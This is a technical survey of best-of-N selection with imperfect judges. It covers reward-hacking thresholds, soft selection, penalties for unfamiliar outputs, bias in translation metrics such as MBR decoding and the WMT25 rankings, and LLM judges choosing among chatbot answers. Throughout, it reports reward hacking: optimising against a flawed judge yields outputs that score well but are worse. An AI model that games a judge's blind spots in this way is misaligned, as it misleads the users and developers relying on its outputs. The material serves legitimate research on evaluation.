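A judge that overrates even a small share of outputs can make selection worse than choosing at random. Suppose true quality equals the judge's percentile rank u, scaled from 0 to 1, except that outputs in the top 1% are worthless. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.94. But the selected output has value only if all N candidates fall outside the top 1%, so expected quality is N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1). This is 0.49 for one candidate, which is the same as choosing at random, 0.81 for ten and 0.36 for 100. If the worthless share is ε, the best N is about 1/√ε, so making that share a hundred times smaller raises the best N only tenfold.

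### Finding the hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues count only a fall in true reward as hacking, and they call the setting where true reward peaks the "hacking threshold". Their definition covers any selection method with an adjustable strength, such as N, if raising the strength increases both the judge's expected score and the divergence from ordinary outputs.

They base the curve's four possible shapes on a theorem stating that, for best-of-N and similar methods, expected true reward changes direction at most once. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it also allows expected true reward to improve steadily.

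The theorem is also too broad, because it requires only that true reward be bounded and non-negative. Suppose outputs are good if their judge rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good output 40% of the time with one candidate, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve changes direction twice. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as judge rank rises.

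The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, uses this shape to find the threshold. It needs a calibration set of outputs with both a judge score and a true score. The true scores can come from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune converts the judge scores to percentiles, estimates the true reward r(u) at each percentile u, and solves for the N at which adding candidates stops changing expected true reward:

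∫ r(u)(1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

In the example with a worthless top 1%, the solution is about 9.5, and nine and ten candidates do equally well.

The calibration happens once and requires only the generator's outputs. However, the solution depends heavily on the highest percentiles, where data are scarcest. A calibration set of 1,000 outputs has only ten in the top 1%. A solution can also be a low point instead of a peak, so it is safer to compare the estimated reward at several values of N.

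Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 summaries of one text, using a judge whose ranking matched true reward except at the top of its range, where the order was reversed. When the reversal affected the top 5%, tuned selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more candidates. They also trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell, the algorithm found the peak. When a judge's ranking ran opposite to true reward throughout, the best setting was to ignore the judge.

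### Choosing less strictly

A developer can also weaken selection without drawing fewer candidates. Soft best-of-N picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/T), where r_i is its score and T is a temperature. At T = 0 the top-scoring candidate is always picked, and at a very high temperature every candidate has nearly the same chance. Khalaf and colleagues show that, at the best temperature for a given N, judge score and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. Lowering the temperature further favours outputs with higher scores but not higher quality.

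Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, work out when soft selection helps in a model simple enough to solve. The generator's answers are normally distributed numbers, and the judge penalizes each answer by its squared distance from a target. A mistaken judge's target differs from the right answer. As strict best-of-N draws more candidates, the winner approaches the judge's target, so its squared error approaches the squared distance between that target and the right answer.

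In the simplest case, the generator's answers are correct on average with variance 1, and the pool is very large. If the judge's target is off by b, the best temperature is 4b² − 2, or zero when that is negative. The expected squared errors are as follows.

| Judge's mistake b | Random choice | Strict choice | Best soft choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.94 |

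Always picking the highest-scored output works best when the judge is good. If the judge is bad, choosing less strictly prevents most of the harm but gains little, because its scores contain little useful information.

The same model yields a finite best N when the judge is sufficiently wrong and the temperature is fixed. Less obviously, the best judge for soft selection has a slightly wrong target. If the generator's answers tend to be too low, a target that is slightly too high works better than the correct one, because soft selection moves the answer only part of the way to the target.

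In slides on the same work, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) give a rule of thumb for other kinds of output. Mild selection helps if higher scores correlate with smaller losses. Strong selection may backfire if large losses correlate with scores far from the average in either direction, as when a judge scores the worst outputs most erratically. A developer can check both conditions on a sample of outputs of known quality.

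Halder and Pehlevan tested these predictions on grade-school mathematics problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator and Mistral-7B-Instruct as the judge. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of candidates and at a temperature above zero. A more detailed judge prompt lowered the best temperature but left the best number of candidates roughly unchanged. The researchers describe the agreement with their theory as qualitative.

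With a stronger judge, which checks each step of a solution, errors fell almost steadily as a power of the number of candidates, N. But the fitted exponents were small: 0.187 for Llama-3-8B and 0.063 for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Halving the errors would therefore take about 40 times as many candidates for Llama-3-8B and 60,000 times as many for the reasoning model. So even with a good judge, extra sampling can stop being worth the compute long before it makes the results worse.

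*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from worst-case bounds. With unlimited candidates, its bound on the loss from strict selection grows with the judge's largest error on any possible output. The bound for soft selection instead uses an average that gives large errors extra weight, but it adds a term for not always choosing the top candidate. Strict selection has the better bound if the judge is perfect, while soft selection can have the better one if a few errors are much larger than the rest. The method with the better bound won't necessarily give better results.

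In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and a language model graded the answers for harmlessness, the target metric. With a weak reward model, scores under strict selection fell in large pools, and softer selection reduced the decline. But all scores with that judge were between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, while those with a strong reward model reached about 0.85, so replacing the judge would have helped far more than softening the selection.

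### The defence of best-of-N by win rate

The case against strict selection changes if success is measured by win rate instead of average true reward. The win rate is the chance that the selected output beats a fresh one from the generator, with ties counting as half. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider it the more natural measure when people only compare outputs and don't rate them numerically. They also measure the judge's error through comparisons, as the share ε of random pairs that it orders wrongly. Under these definitions, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method could offer from the same samples and scores.

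Audrey Huang and colleagues, including Block, had proved in 2025 that best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward. Both results can be true because the earlier proof relies on rare outputs whose true reward is extreme. Such outputs barely affect a win rate, which counts a disastrous answer and a slightly inferior one equally as losses. The defence is therefore stronger for uses such as creative writing, where a bad choice is merely disappointing, than for medical advice, where one dangerous answer can outweigh many small improvements.

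Best-of-N makes any output at most N times as likely, so the share of comparisons the judge misorders rises from ε to at most Nε. Outputs chosen by a perfect judge would win N/(N + 1) of comparisons, so the win rate with an imperfect judge is at least N/(N + 1) − Nε. With ε = 1%, this lower bound peaks at 81% with nine candidates.

This guarantee is too cautious for most real judges because it assumes that their mistakes fall where they do the most harm. If ε exceeds one in 12, it guarantees no more than the 50% that random choice achieves, whatever the value of N. Yet in the joint-normal model, a judge with a correlation of 0.6 misorders about 30% of pairs and still recovers 60% of the possible gain.

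Sriraman and Block accept that too large an N still leads to reward hacking. To address this, they fix a number M, draw N candidates and choose at random among the N/M highest-scoring ones. With M = 16 and N = 160, for example, the user receives one of the top ten outputs. The guarantee never worsens as N grows, but once N is well above M, further candidates add almost nothing, and the developer must choose M instead of N.

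### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

Soft selection treats two candidates with the same score alike, even if one is far stranger than the other. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for strangeness from each candidate's score. They call the method "caution" because it inverts a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar situations.

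The method trains a small second network on ordinary outputs from the generator to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. Its predictions should be accurate for familiar outputs and poor for unusual ones, so the prediction error serves as the penalty. Training requires prompts but no human labels. Scoring a candidate takes about twice as much compute as before.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct produced up to 512 answers per problem. The researchers trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They then tested it on GSM8K, on the harder MATH-500, and on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that are mostly not mathematical. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512.

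| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the downturn on GSM8K and also raised the peak, which choosing a better N could not have done. On the other two tasks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar output worked best. The reward model's choices on BBH-Hard were so poor at N = 512 that giving its score any weight made the results worse. The right balance therefore depends on how reliable the judge is for the task, and finding that out requires some answers of known quality, which HedgeTune also needs.

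The second network must predict the reward model's own representation. When it predicted the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger versions of the second network had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave lower accuracy, apparently because they could also predict the representations of unusual outputs.

Part of the improvement may also come from enforcing the answer format, which a simple filter could do with less computation. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked 1,000 answers to a word problem about laundry and put first a long, step-by-step solution that was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For a different problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. The penalty can't screen out a wrong answer that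 looks like the generator's usual work, and on problems that the generator usually gets wrong, it may penalize the correct answer for being unfamiliar.

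## Translations chosen by automatic metrics

Most of the reward-model experiments above used another model in place of human judgment. Machine translation research provides a more direct check because researchers often pay people to rate the outputs that a judge has chosen. The field calls its automatic judges "metrics", and this section does the same, except that "target metric" means the human raters' score.

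### Quality-estimation reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Older translation metrics, such as BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a reference translation written by a person. Newer ones, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Most metrics of both kinds need a reference, but none exists when a system translates a new text. Developers can work around this in two ways.

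Quality-estimation (QE) reranking is ordinary best-of-N selection with a reference-free judge, a network that sees only the source text and the candidate.

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses a metric that needs a reference translation, with the candidates serving as references for one another. The system scores each candidate against all the others and selects the one with the highest average score.

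Take the German sentence "Der Laden schließt um 18 Uhr", which means that the shop closes at 6 pm. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate | QE score | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | MBR average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The shop closes at 6 pm. | 0.80 | – | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| B: The store closes at 6 pm. | 0.83 | 0.90 | – | 0.86 | 0.880 |
| C: The shop closes at 8 pm. | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | – | 0.905 |

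Reranking picks B. MBR decoding picks A, whose wording is closest to the rest of the pool, but it ranks C second, ahead of a correct translation, because this metric barely penalizes the wrong hour. If the metric subtracted 0.4 from the score whenever it compared a translation that says 6 with one that says 8, C's average would drop to 0.505 and C would come last.

As a formula, MBR decoding picks the candidate h with the largest value of

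(1/|S|) × Σ u(h, s), summed over every s in S

where u is the metric and S is the set of stand-in references. The name comes from decision theory. If the generator's samples fairly represent what the true translation might be, this choice minimizes the expected loss, or risk. With a metric that gave 1 to identical texts and 0 to all others, the method would reduce to majority voting. It is also expensive: for 128 candidates, reranking takes 128 scores and MBR decoding about 16,000 comparisons.

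### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this decoding method to look for faults in COMET. They trained German-English translation models in both directions, drew 100 samples for each of about 2,000 sentences, and chose among the samples with each of BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF) and two versions of COMET. One source sentence gives 1970 as the year a musician left a band, but the translation chosen with COMET gives 1980. In several such cases, most of the samples had the right number.

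The researchers then checked the apparent number errors by hand. BLEU's choices got 4.4% of numbers wrong and chrF++'s got 4.6% wrong, compared with 7.2% for one version of COMET and 16.6% for a newer version. COMET's choices also did worse on people's names in translation into German. Their names matched the reference about 54% of the time, compared with about 62% for the older metrics' choices and 78% for a second human translation.

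In an earlier test, COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than a copy with the number swapped. Real candidates, however, differ in many ways at once. If a metric deducts only a little for a wrong number, slightly better phrasing elsewhere can outweigh the error. A judge can therefore pass a test on isolated errors and still choose badly from a pool of real candidates.

Retraining COMET on synthetic examples closed only part of the gap with the human reference in how well numbers in the translation matched those in the source. For German to English, the match rose from 90.3% to 92.7%, close to the reference's 93.2%. For English to German, it rose from 89.1% to 90.2%, compared with the reference's 93.5%.

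Beam search, which builds one translation by keeping only the most probable partial versions at each step, translated numbers more accurately than MBR decoding with any of the metrics. The random samples that MBR decoding chooses from contain mistakes that the generator's most probable output avoids, and a metric that doesn't detect a certain kind of mistake will select some translations that contain it.

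### 128 candidates and 400 rated segments

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested many more metrics and had people rate the results. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, produced 128 candidate translations of each source text in 14 language pairs. The researchers used one metric at a time to choose a translation from each pool, then scored each metric's choices with all the metrics. Their baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model produces a single translation by taking the most probable next word or word fragment at every step.

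The table below shows part of the resulting matrix, averaged over the language pairs. Each row is a way of choosing translations, and each column is a way of evaluating them. Higher scores are better except for MetricX, where lower is better.

| Chosen with | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
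| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Translations score highest on each metric when that same metric was used to choose them. This is true by definition for CometKiwi, which doesn't use a human reference. It is an empirical result for the other metrics, which were used without the reference for selection but with it for evaluation. Scores on related metrics also rise. Choosing with CometKiwi raises the XCOMET score by 4.3 points but lowers chrF, which is based on character matches, by 5.5.

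Human raters marked errors in translations of 400 source segments in each of six language pairs: English to German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese to English. Each segment had 11 or 15 translations, for a total of nearly 30,000 ratings. The raters followed Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that converts marked errors into a penalty between 0 and 25. The same rater scored all the translations of a given segment, so a strict rater affected every method equally.

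Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding. In four cases the chosen translations were significantly worse: MetricX for Chinese to English, MetricX-QE (its reference-free version) and IndicCOMET for Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE for Swahili. Other neural metrics had scored the same translations as significantly better than the greedy ones.

An ensemble of metrics did beat greedy decoding. The researchers ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and took the one with the best average rank. The most successful ensemble combined the metrics whose licences allow commercial use, including MetricX, COMET22 and BLEURT (another neural metric) as well as older formulas such as BLEU and chrF. It had the lowest penalty of all the methods in every language pair except English to Hindi, and its overall advantage over greedy decoding was statistically significant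 (p < 0.001).

The ratings for Chinese user reviews translated into English show how single metrics went wrong. The figures are average penalties, so lower is better.

| Type of error | Greedy | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 1.23 | 2.36 | 2.24 | 1.35 |
| Other | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.83 | 2.06 |

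Selecting with a single metric produced translations that were smoother but less faithful to the source. In one Chinese text, a customer phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it will go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. XCOMET-XXL scored it 1.000, compared with 0.999 for the greedy translation, and MetricX put it ahead of a flawless candidate by 0.005. CometKiwi and COMET22 both scored it well below the greedy translation, so an ensemble that includes them can rule out such a candidate.

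Part of the reason may be that MetricX compares a candidate only with the stand-in references, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that occurs in many of the samples looks like agreement. XCOMET does use the source, though, and led to the same choice.

In earlier human evaluations, translations chosen with a single metric did beat greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that older translation systems produced more clumsy phrasing, which could be removed by selecting with a metric. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters scored them above the human references in all six language pairs. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they did check whether unfamiliar kinds of text explained the result and found no clear pattern.

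A metric can choose better than chance and still fail to beat greedy decoding, because a random sample is usually worse than the greedy output. In the joint-normal model, a metric with a correlation of 0.3 that picks from 128 candidates gains about 0.8 standard deviations over the average sample. If the greedy translation is already that far above average, selection does not improve on it. In this experiment, individual metrics had low rank correlations with the ratings, between 0.03 and 0.34, although the researchers could measure them only on translations that some method had already chosen.

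The human results come from one generator, with one rater per translation. The ensemble's advantage also varied by type of text. In the two language pairs with this breakdown, the ensemble had a lower penalty than greedy decoding on five types and a higher one on both sets of news articles.

### Why a related metric shares the bias

Researchers who choose translations with one metric often evaluate them with another, assuming the second is a fair test. A small extension of the normal model shows when that assumption fails. Suppose the first metric's score is Q + C + U and the second's is Q + C + V, where Q is true quality, C is the error the metrics share, and U and V are errors specific to the first and second metric. All four variables are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for Q and c for C.

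Choosing candidates with a high first score raises Q, C and U in proportion to their variances, so C rises by c for every unit of real improvement in Q. The second metric's own error V doesn't change on average, so that metric rises by 1 + c. If c = 1, half of that rise is false improvement, even though nobody used the second metric to choose candidates. A third metric from the same family would rise by the same amount.

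Neural translation metrics are likely to share errors because their developers train them on similar human ratings with similar architectures. In the matrix above, translations chosen with MetricX-QE score better than greedy ones on six other neural metrics, but raters considered them worse. The older formulas don't reliably show which translations are better either, because they reward wording that matches a reference translation and may give a low score to a good translation that uses different words.

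Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They had Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, produce 20 Chinese candidates for each English sentence and used COMET to choose one. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4 while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Both metrics moved in the same direction on about 63% of sentences, but on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. Choosing with BLEURT distorted the relation between COMET and chrF similarly but less strongly.

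The same distortion appeared when automatic scores were compared with human scores from the 2024 round of WMT, a yearly translation competition. One entrant, a larger Tower-v2 model, chose its translations with COMET. It ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but human raters disagreed with that ranking.

Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 example translations that a metric had selected from 10 million. Models scored higher on the metric that had selected their training data, but neural metrics and older formulas usually both indicated that the filtering had helped.

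They also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method learns to predict a COMET score from the scores of several other metrics, using translations that no metric has influenced. It then replaces the inflated COMET score with the predicted one. On comparisons between Tower-v2 and other strong systems, the corrected scores had an agreement of 0.685 with human raters (1 is perfect), compared with 0.678 for uncorrected COMET. MetricX and CometKiwi reached only about 0.65, so switching to either of them was no better than continuing to use COMET, the metric used to choose the translations.

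An ensemble helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Neural translation metrics and character-matching formulas evidently make different mistakes, but language models judging mathematics often accept the same wrong answer.

### The 2025 translation competition

WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, published two rankings of the same systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) combined five automatic judges. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) later gave the official ranking by human raters. Together, the two rankings allow a comparison of task-specific and generalist judges.

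Three of the five judges were task-specific metrics: CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX. The other two were general-purpose language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The organizers gave both the GEMBA-ESA prompt, which asks for a rating of the translation without showing a reference.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, came first in the combined automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning with two judges as the reward. One was XCOMET-XXL, a larger relative of the XCOMET model in the ranking, and the other was the GEMBA prompt run on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Its main rival was Gemini-2.5-Pro, a general-purpose model that the organizers prompted to translate and whose training is not public.

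The following table shows how much higher each judge scored Gemini-2.5-Pro than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 13 language pairs. A negative number means Shy-hunyuan-MT scored higher. CometKiwi and XCOMET scores are multiplied by 100. Human scores run from 0 to 100, except for Korean, where raters used MQM penalties.

| Language pair | Human raters | GPT-4.1 | Command A | CometKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
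| English–Egyptian Arabic | 57.4 | 9.5 | 3.2 | −10.6 | −12.1 |
| English–Icelandic | 14.4 | 3.7 | −2.4 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| English–Estonian | 8.5 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −2.0 | −3.8 |
| English–Japanese | 5.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
| Czech–German | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| English–Russian | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | −2.3 | −7.7 |
| English–Serbian | 2.0 | 3.9 | −2.0 | −2.4 | −7.4 |
| English–Ukrainian | 1.9 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | −7.2 |
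| English–Czech | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 | −2.5 | −6.5 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1.1 | 4.2 | 2.3 | −1.9 | −1.0 |
| English–Italian | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | no score | −8.3 |
| English–Korean | −0.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.4 | −5.3 |
| English–Chinese | −4.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −6.4 |

Raters scored Gemini-2.5-Pro higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT in 11 of the 13 language pairs, although the Italian and Korean results are statistical ties. GPT-4.1's scores matched the raters' order in 11 pairs and Command A's in nine. CometKiwi and XCOMET matched it only for Chinese and Korean. MetricX (not shown) scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher in 12 pairs and tied the two systems in the other.

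Apart from the Korean tie, Command A disagreed with the raters on Icelandic, Estonian and Serbian. Its developers had not optimized it for any of these languages, which probably explains the errors, since a generalist judge still needs to know the language it is judging.

These counts cover only one pair of systems, and a judge that always favoured Gemini would also have been right 11 times. Egyptian Arabic, where the gap was largest, allows a broader check because raters scored 18 systems there. The last column below gives the rank correlation between each judge's scores and the raters' scores, calculated from the published figures.

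| Judge | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Rank correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60.6 | 3.2 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.5 | 75.0 | 0.74 |
| Command A | 79.5 | 76.3 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | −7.6 | −5.7 | −0.43 |
| XCOMET | 0.267 | 0.388 | −0.56 |
| CometKiwi | 0.552 | 0.658 | −0.83 |

The rankings from all three task-specific metrics correlated negatively with the raters' ranking. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the required Egyptian dialect. Metrics such as CometKiwi don't receive the name of the target language, so they can give a high score to a good translation into the wrong variety of Arabic. The GEMBA prompt does name the target language, but GPT-4.1 still took only about ten points off for output that raters considered almost worthless. Command A gave its highest score, 80.0,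 to a system that raters scored 3.2.

Another comparison holds the underlying model fixed. Command A was entered both in its ordinary form and as CommandA-WMT, a version its developers had tuned on preferences between translations and combined with MBR decoding. Raters scored both versions in seven of the 13 language pairs. The tuned version was better in five, slightly worse for Czech to German and far worse for Egyptian Arabic, where its score was 34.6 compared with 74.0 for the ordinary version. The task-specific metrics scored the tuned version higher every time they rated both. GPT-4.1 also scored it higher everywhere except Egyptian Arabic, where it gave the tuned version 75.4 and the ordinary version 80.0. This kind of optimization therefore often improved the translations, but in the one case where it made them much worse, GPT-4.1 was the only automatic judge to score them lower.

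### How much of this is due to breadth

On these systems, the raters' scores agreed more with GPT-4.1 than with the task-specific metrics, and the same was true to a lesser extent of Command A. It is less clear that breadth was the reason, because in Egyptian Arabic the generalist judges were given the name of the dialect and the other metrics weren't. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, suggests how much such information can matter. The organizers scored it only with chrF++, which has no built-in knowledge of languages but compares each translation with a human reference. It placed Gemini-2.5-Pro well above Shy-hunyuan-MT, as did the raters, who scored them 94.9 and 1.7.

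The judges also differed in how closely they were related to the training reward. XCOMET is a smaller version of the metric that helped to train Shy-hunyuan-MT, and CometKiwi belongs to the same family. GPT-4.1 shares only the GEMBA prompt with the other part of the reward, which used DeepSeek-V3. A system trained solely against GPT-4.1 might have inflated that judge's scores just as much. But Shy-hunyuan-MT trained against the GEMBA prompt, so GPT-4.1's scores for it may already be too high. If so, GPT-4.1 still ranked the two systems correctly.

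GPT-4.1 competed as well as judged, and language-model judges tend to favour output from their own family. That can't directly explain a preference for Gemini over Shy-hunyuan-MT, since neither is an OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 also showed no obvious favouritism in Egyptian Arabic, where it scored its own translations 84.1 and Gemini's 84.5, while raters put GPT-4.1's more than 16 points ahead. It could still have a subtler bias towards the style of large general-purpose models.

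The human scores also have weaknesses. One person rated all the Czech–German translations. For English to Chinese, where the raters preferred Shy-hunyuan-MT, the correlation between annotators who scored the same material was only 0.23. In Serbian, some raters marked every word as an error when a system used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, so a researcher rescored 40 documents from nine of the entries. Gemini-2.5-Pro still scored slightly higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT, 87.4 to 85.8.

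The competition was not a controlled experiment either. The entrants chose their own base models, data and rewards, and GPT-4.1 differs from the task-specific metrics in many ways besides breadth.

A judge that ranks systems well may be worse at choosing among translations of one sentence. A system's score averages over many passages, which cancels much of the judge's noise, while selection depends on each individual score. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models did well at comparing whole systems, but that older metrics that use a reference translation beat them on individual segments. A system choosing among its own candidates has no human reference, so it can't use those metrics directly, though MBR decoding imitates them.

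Pombal and colleagues provide some direct evidence about selection with language-model judges. They chose Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built to evaluate other models' output on many kinds of task. Prometheus 2's average rating rose from 3.54 with greedy decoding to 4.06 with selection, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. No human rated these translations, and metrics that weren't used to choose them may score them too low, so the fall doesn't prove that quality declined. But choosing translations with task-specific metrics produces the same pattern.

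## General language models choosing among chatbot answers

The translation results don't show how well a general-purpose language model chooses among several answers to one prompt. Landesberg tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question anonymous chatbots and vote on the replies. Each prompt had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The judge saw one answer at a time and gave it a whole number from 0 to 100, with no explanation. Landesberg says the judge was GPT-5, but evidence discussed below suggests it was a much weaker model.

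Recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice, was only 21.0%, even though the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, which many developers would accept. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice if no two answers tied for best.

### Agreement between prompts and within them

An invented example with two prompts shows how a high correlation can go with bad choices.

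| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Judge score | Quality minus prompt average | Score minus prompt average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 90 | 80 | +5 | −5 |
| 1 | B | 80 | 90 | −5 | +5 |
| 2 | C | 40 | 30 | +5 | −5 |
| 2 | D | 30 | 40 | −5 | +5 |

The correlation between quality and score is 0.92, because the answers to prompt 1 are much better than those to prompt 2 and the judge scores them higher. But for each prompt, the judge picks the worse answer (B and D). The correlation is the sum of a between-prompt part, 0.96 here, and a within-prompt part, −0.04, and only the within-prompt part matters for selection.

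In Landesberg's data, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is therefore

r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, so the second term is only about 0.06. A judge that ordered the answers to each prompt at random would still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

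The choice of candidates can inflate these figures too. The dataset had a fifth answer to each prompt, which a model had written to be unhelpful. The judge correctly ordered 98.2% of the pairs containing such an answer. Including these answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the other four apart.

### Ties

The judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt, while the reference scores tied in 16.1%. Landesberg reports that at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. When chance breaks such a tie, the judge can pick a single best answer at most half the time.

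The judge and the reference agreed on 67.6% of the pairs where neither gave a tie. Agreement drops to 55.2% if each tie counts as a coin toss.

The ties arise mainly because the judge gives similar answers the same mark, not because too few scores are available. If the judge used 20 values equally often and at random, only 5% of pairs would tie, and in Landesberg's simulation a 20-level scale reduced recovery only slightly. Landesberg also rounded the scores to 20 levels and nothing changed, but the scores already took only about 20 values, so that test shows little.

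Breaking ties helps only if the information used to break them reflects quality. On a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Rescoring just the two leading answers, and only when they were close, achieved most of that improvement with about 8 calls to the judge per prompt instead of 20. Landesberg also adjusted the scores of five judges for answer length. This broke ties and raised recovery by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but agreement on individual pairs fell by 3.7 points because length was a poor guide to quality.

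Because of ties, the gap between the top two scores was almost always zero, so it was also a poor guide to which prompts a developer should send to a stronger judge. Asking the judge for a range as well as a score worked better. When a quarter of the prompts could be checked, choosing those with the widest ranges captured 26% of the achievable benefit, compared with 5% for choosing by the gap. The judge's 95% intervals were too narrow, containing the reference score only 74% of the time, but their relative widths were still informative.

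### Scoring answers separately or comparing them

Comparing two answers directly prevents the ties that occur when a judge scores them separately and gives both the same score. Landesberg ran such comparisons on 7,000 pairs, allowing a "tie" only when the answers were indistinguishable.

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with reference on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
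| Agreement with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of the pairs, the two answers got the same score when scored separately, but one was better according to the reference. Comparing the answers directly produced a choice for nearly all of these pairs, and that choice was right 78.5% of the time.

The recovery figures equal 2p − 1, where p is the agreement rate with ties counted as half. With two candidates, this matches the usual definition of recovery only if the quality gap is the same in every pair. Direct comparison was right 66% of the time on small gaps and 94% on large ones, where the choice matters most, so its recovery under the usual definition is probably above 61.2%. But 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which makes both methods look better.

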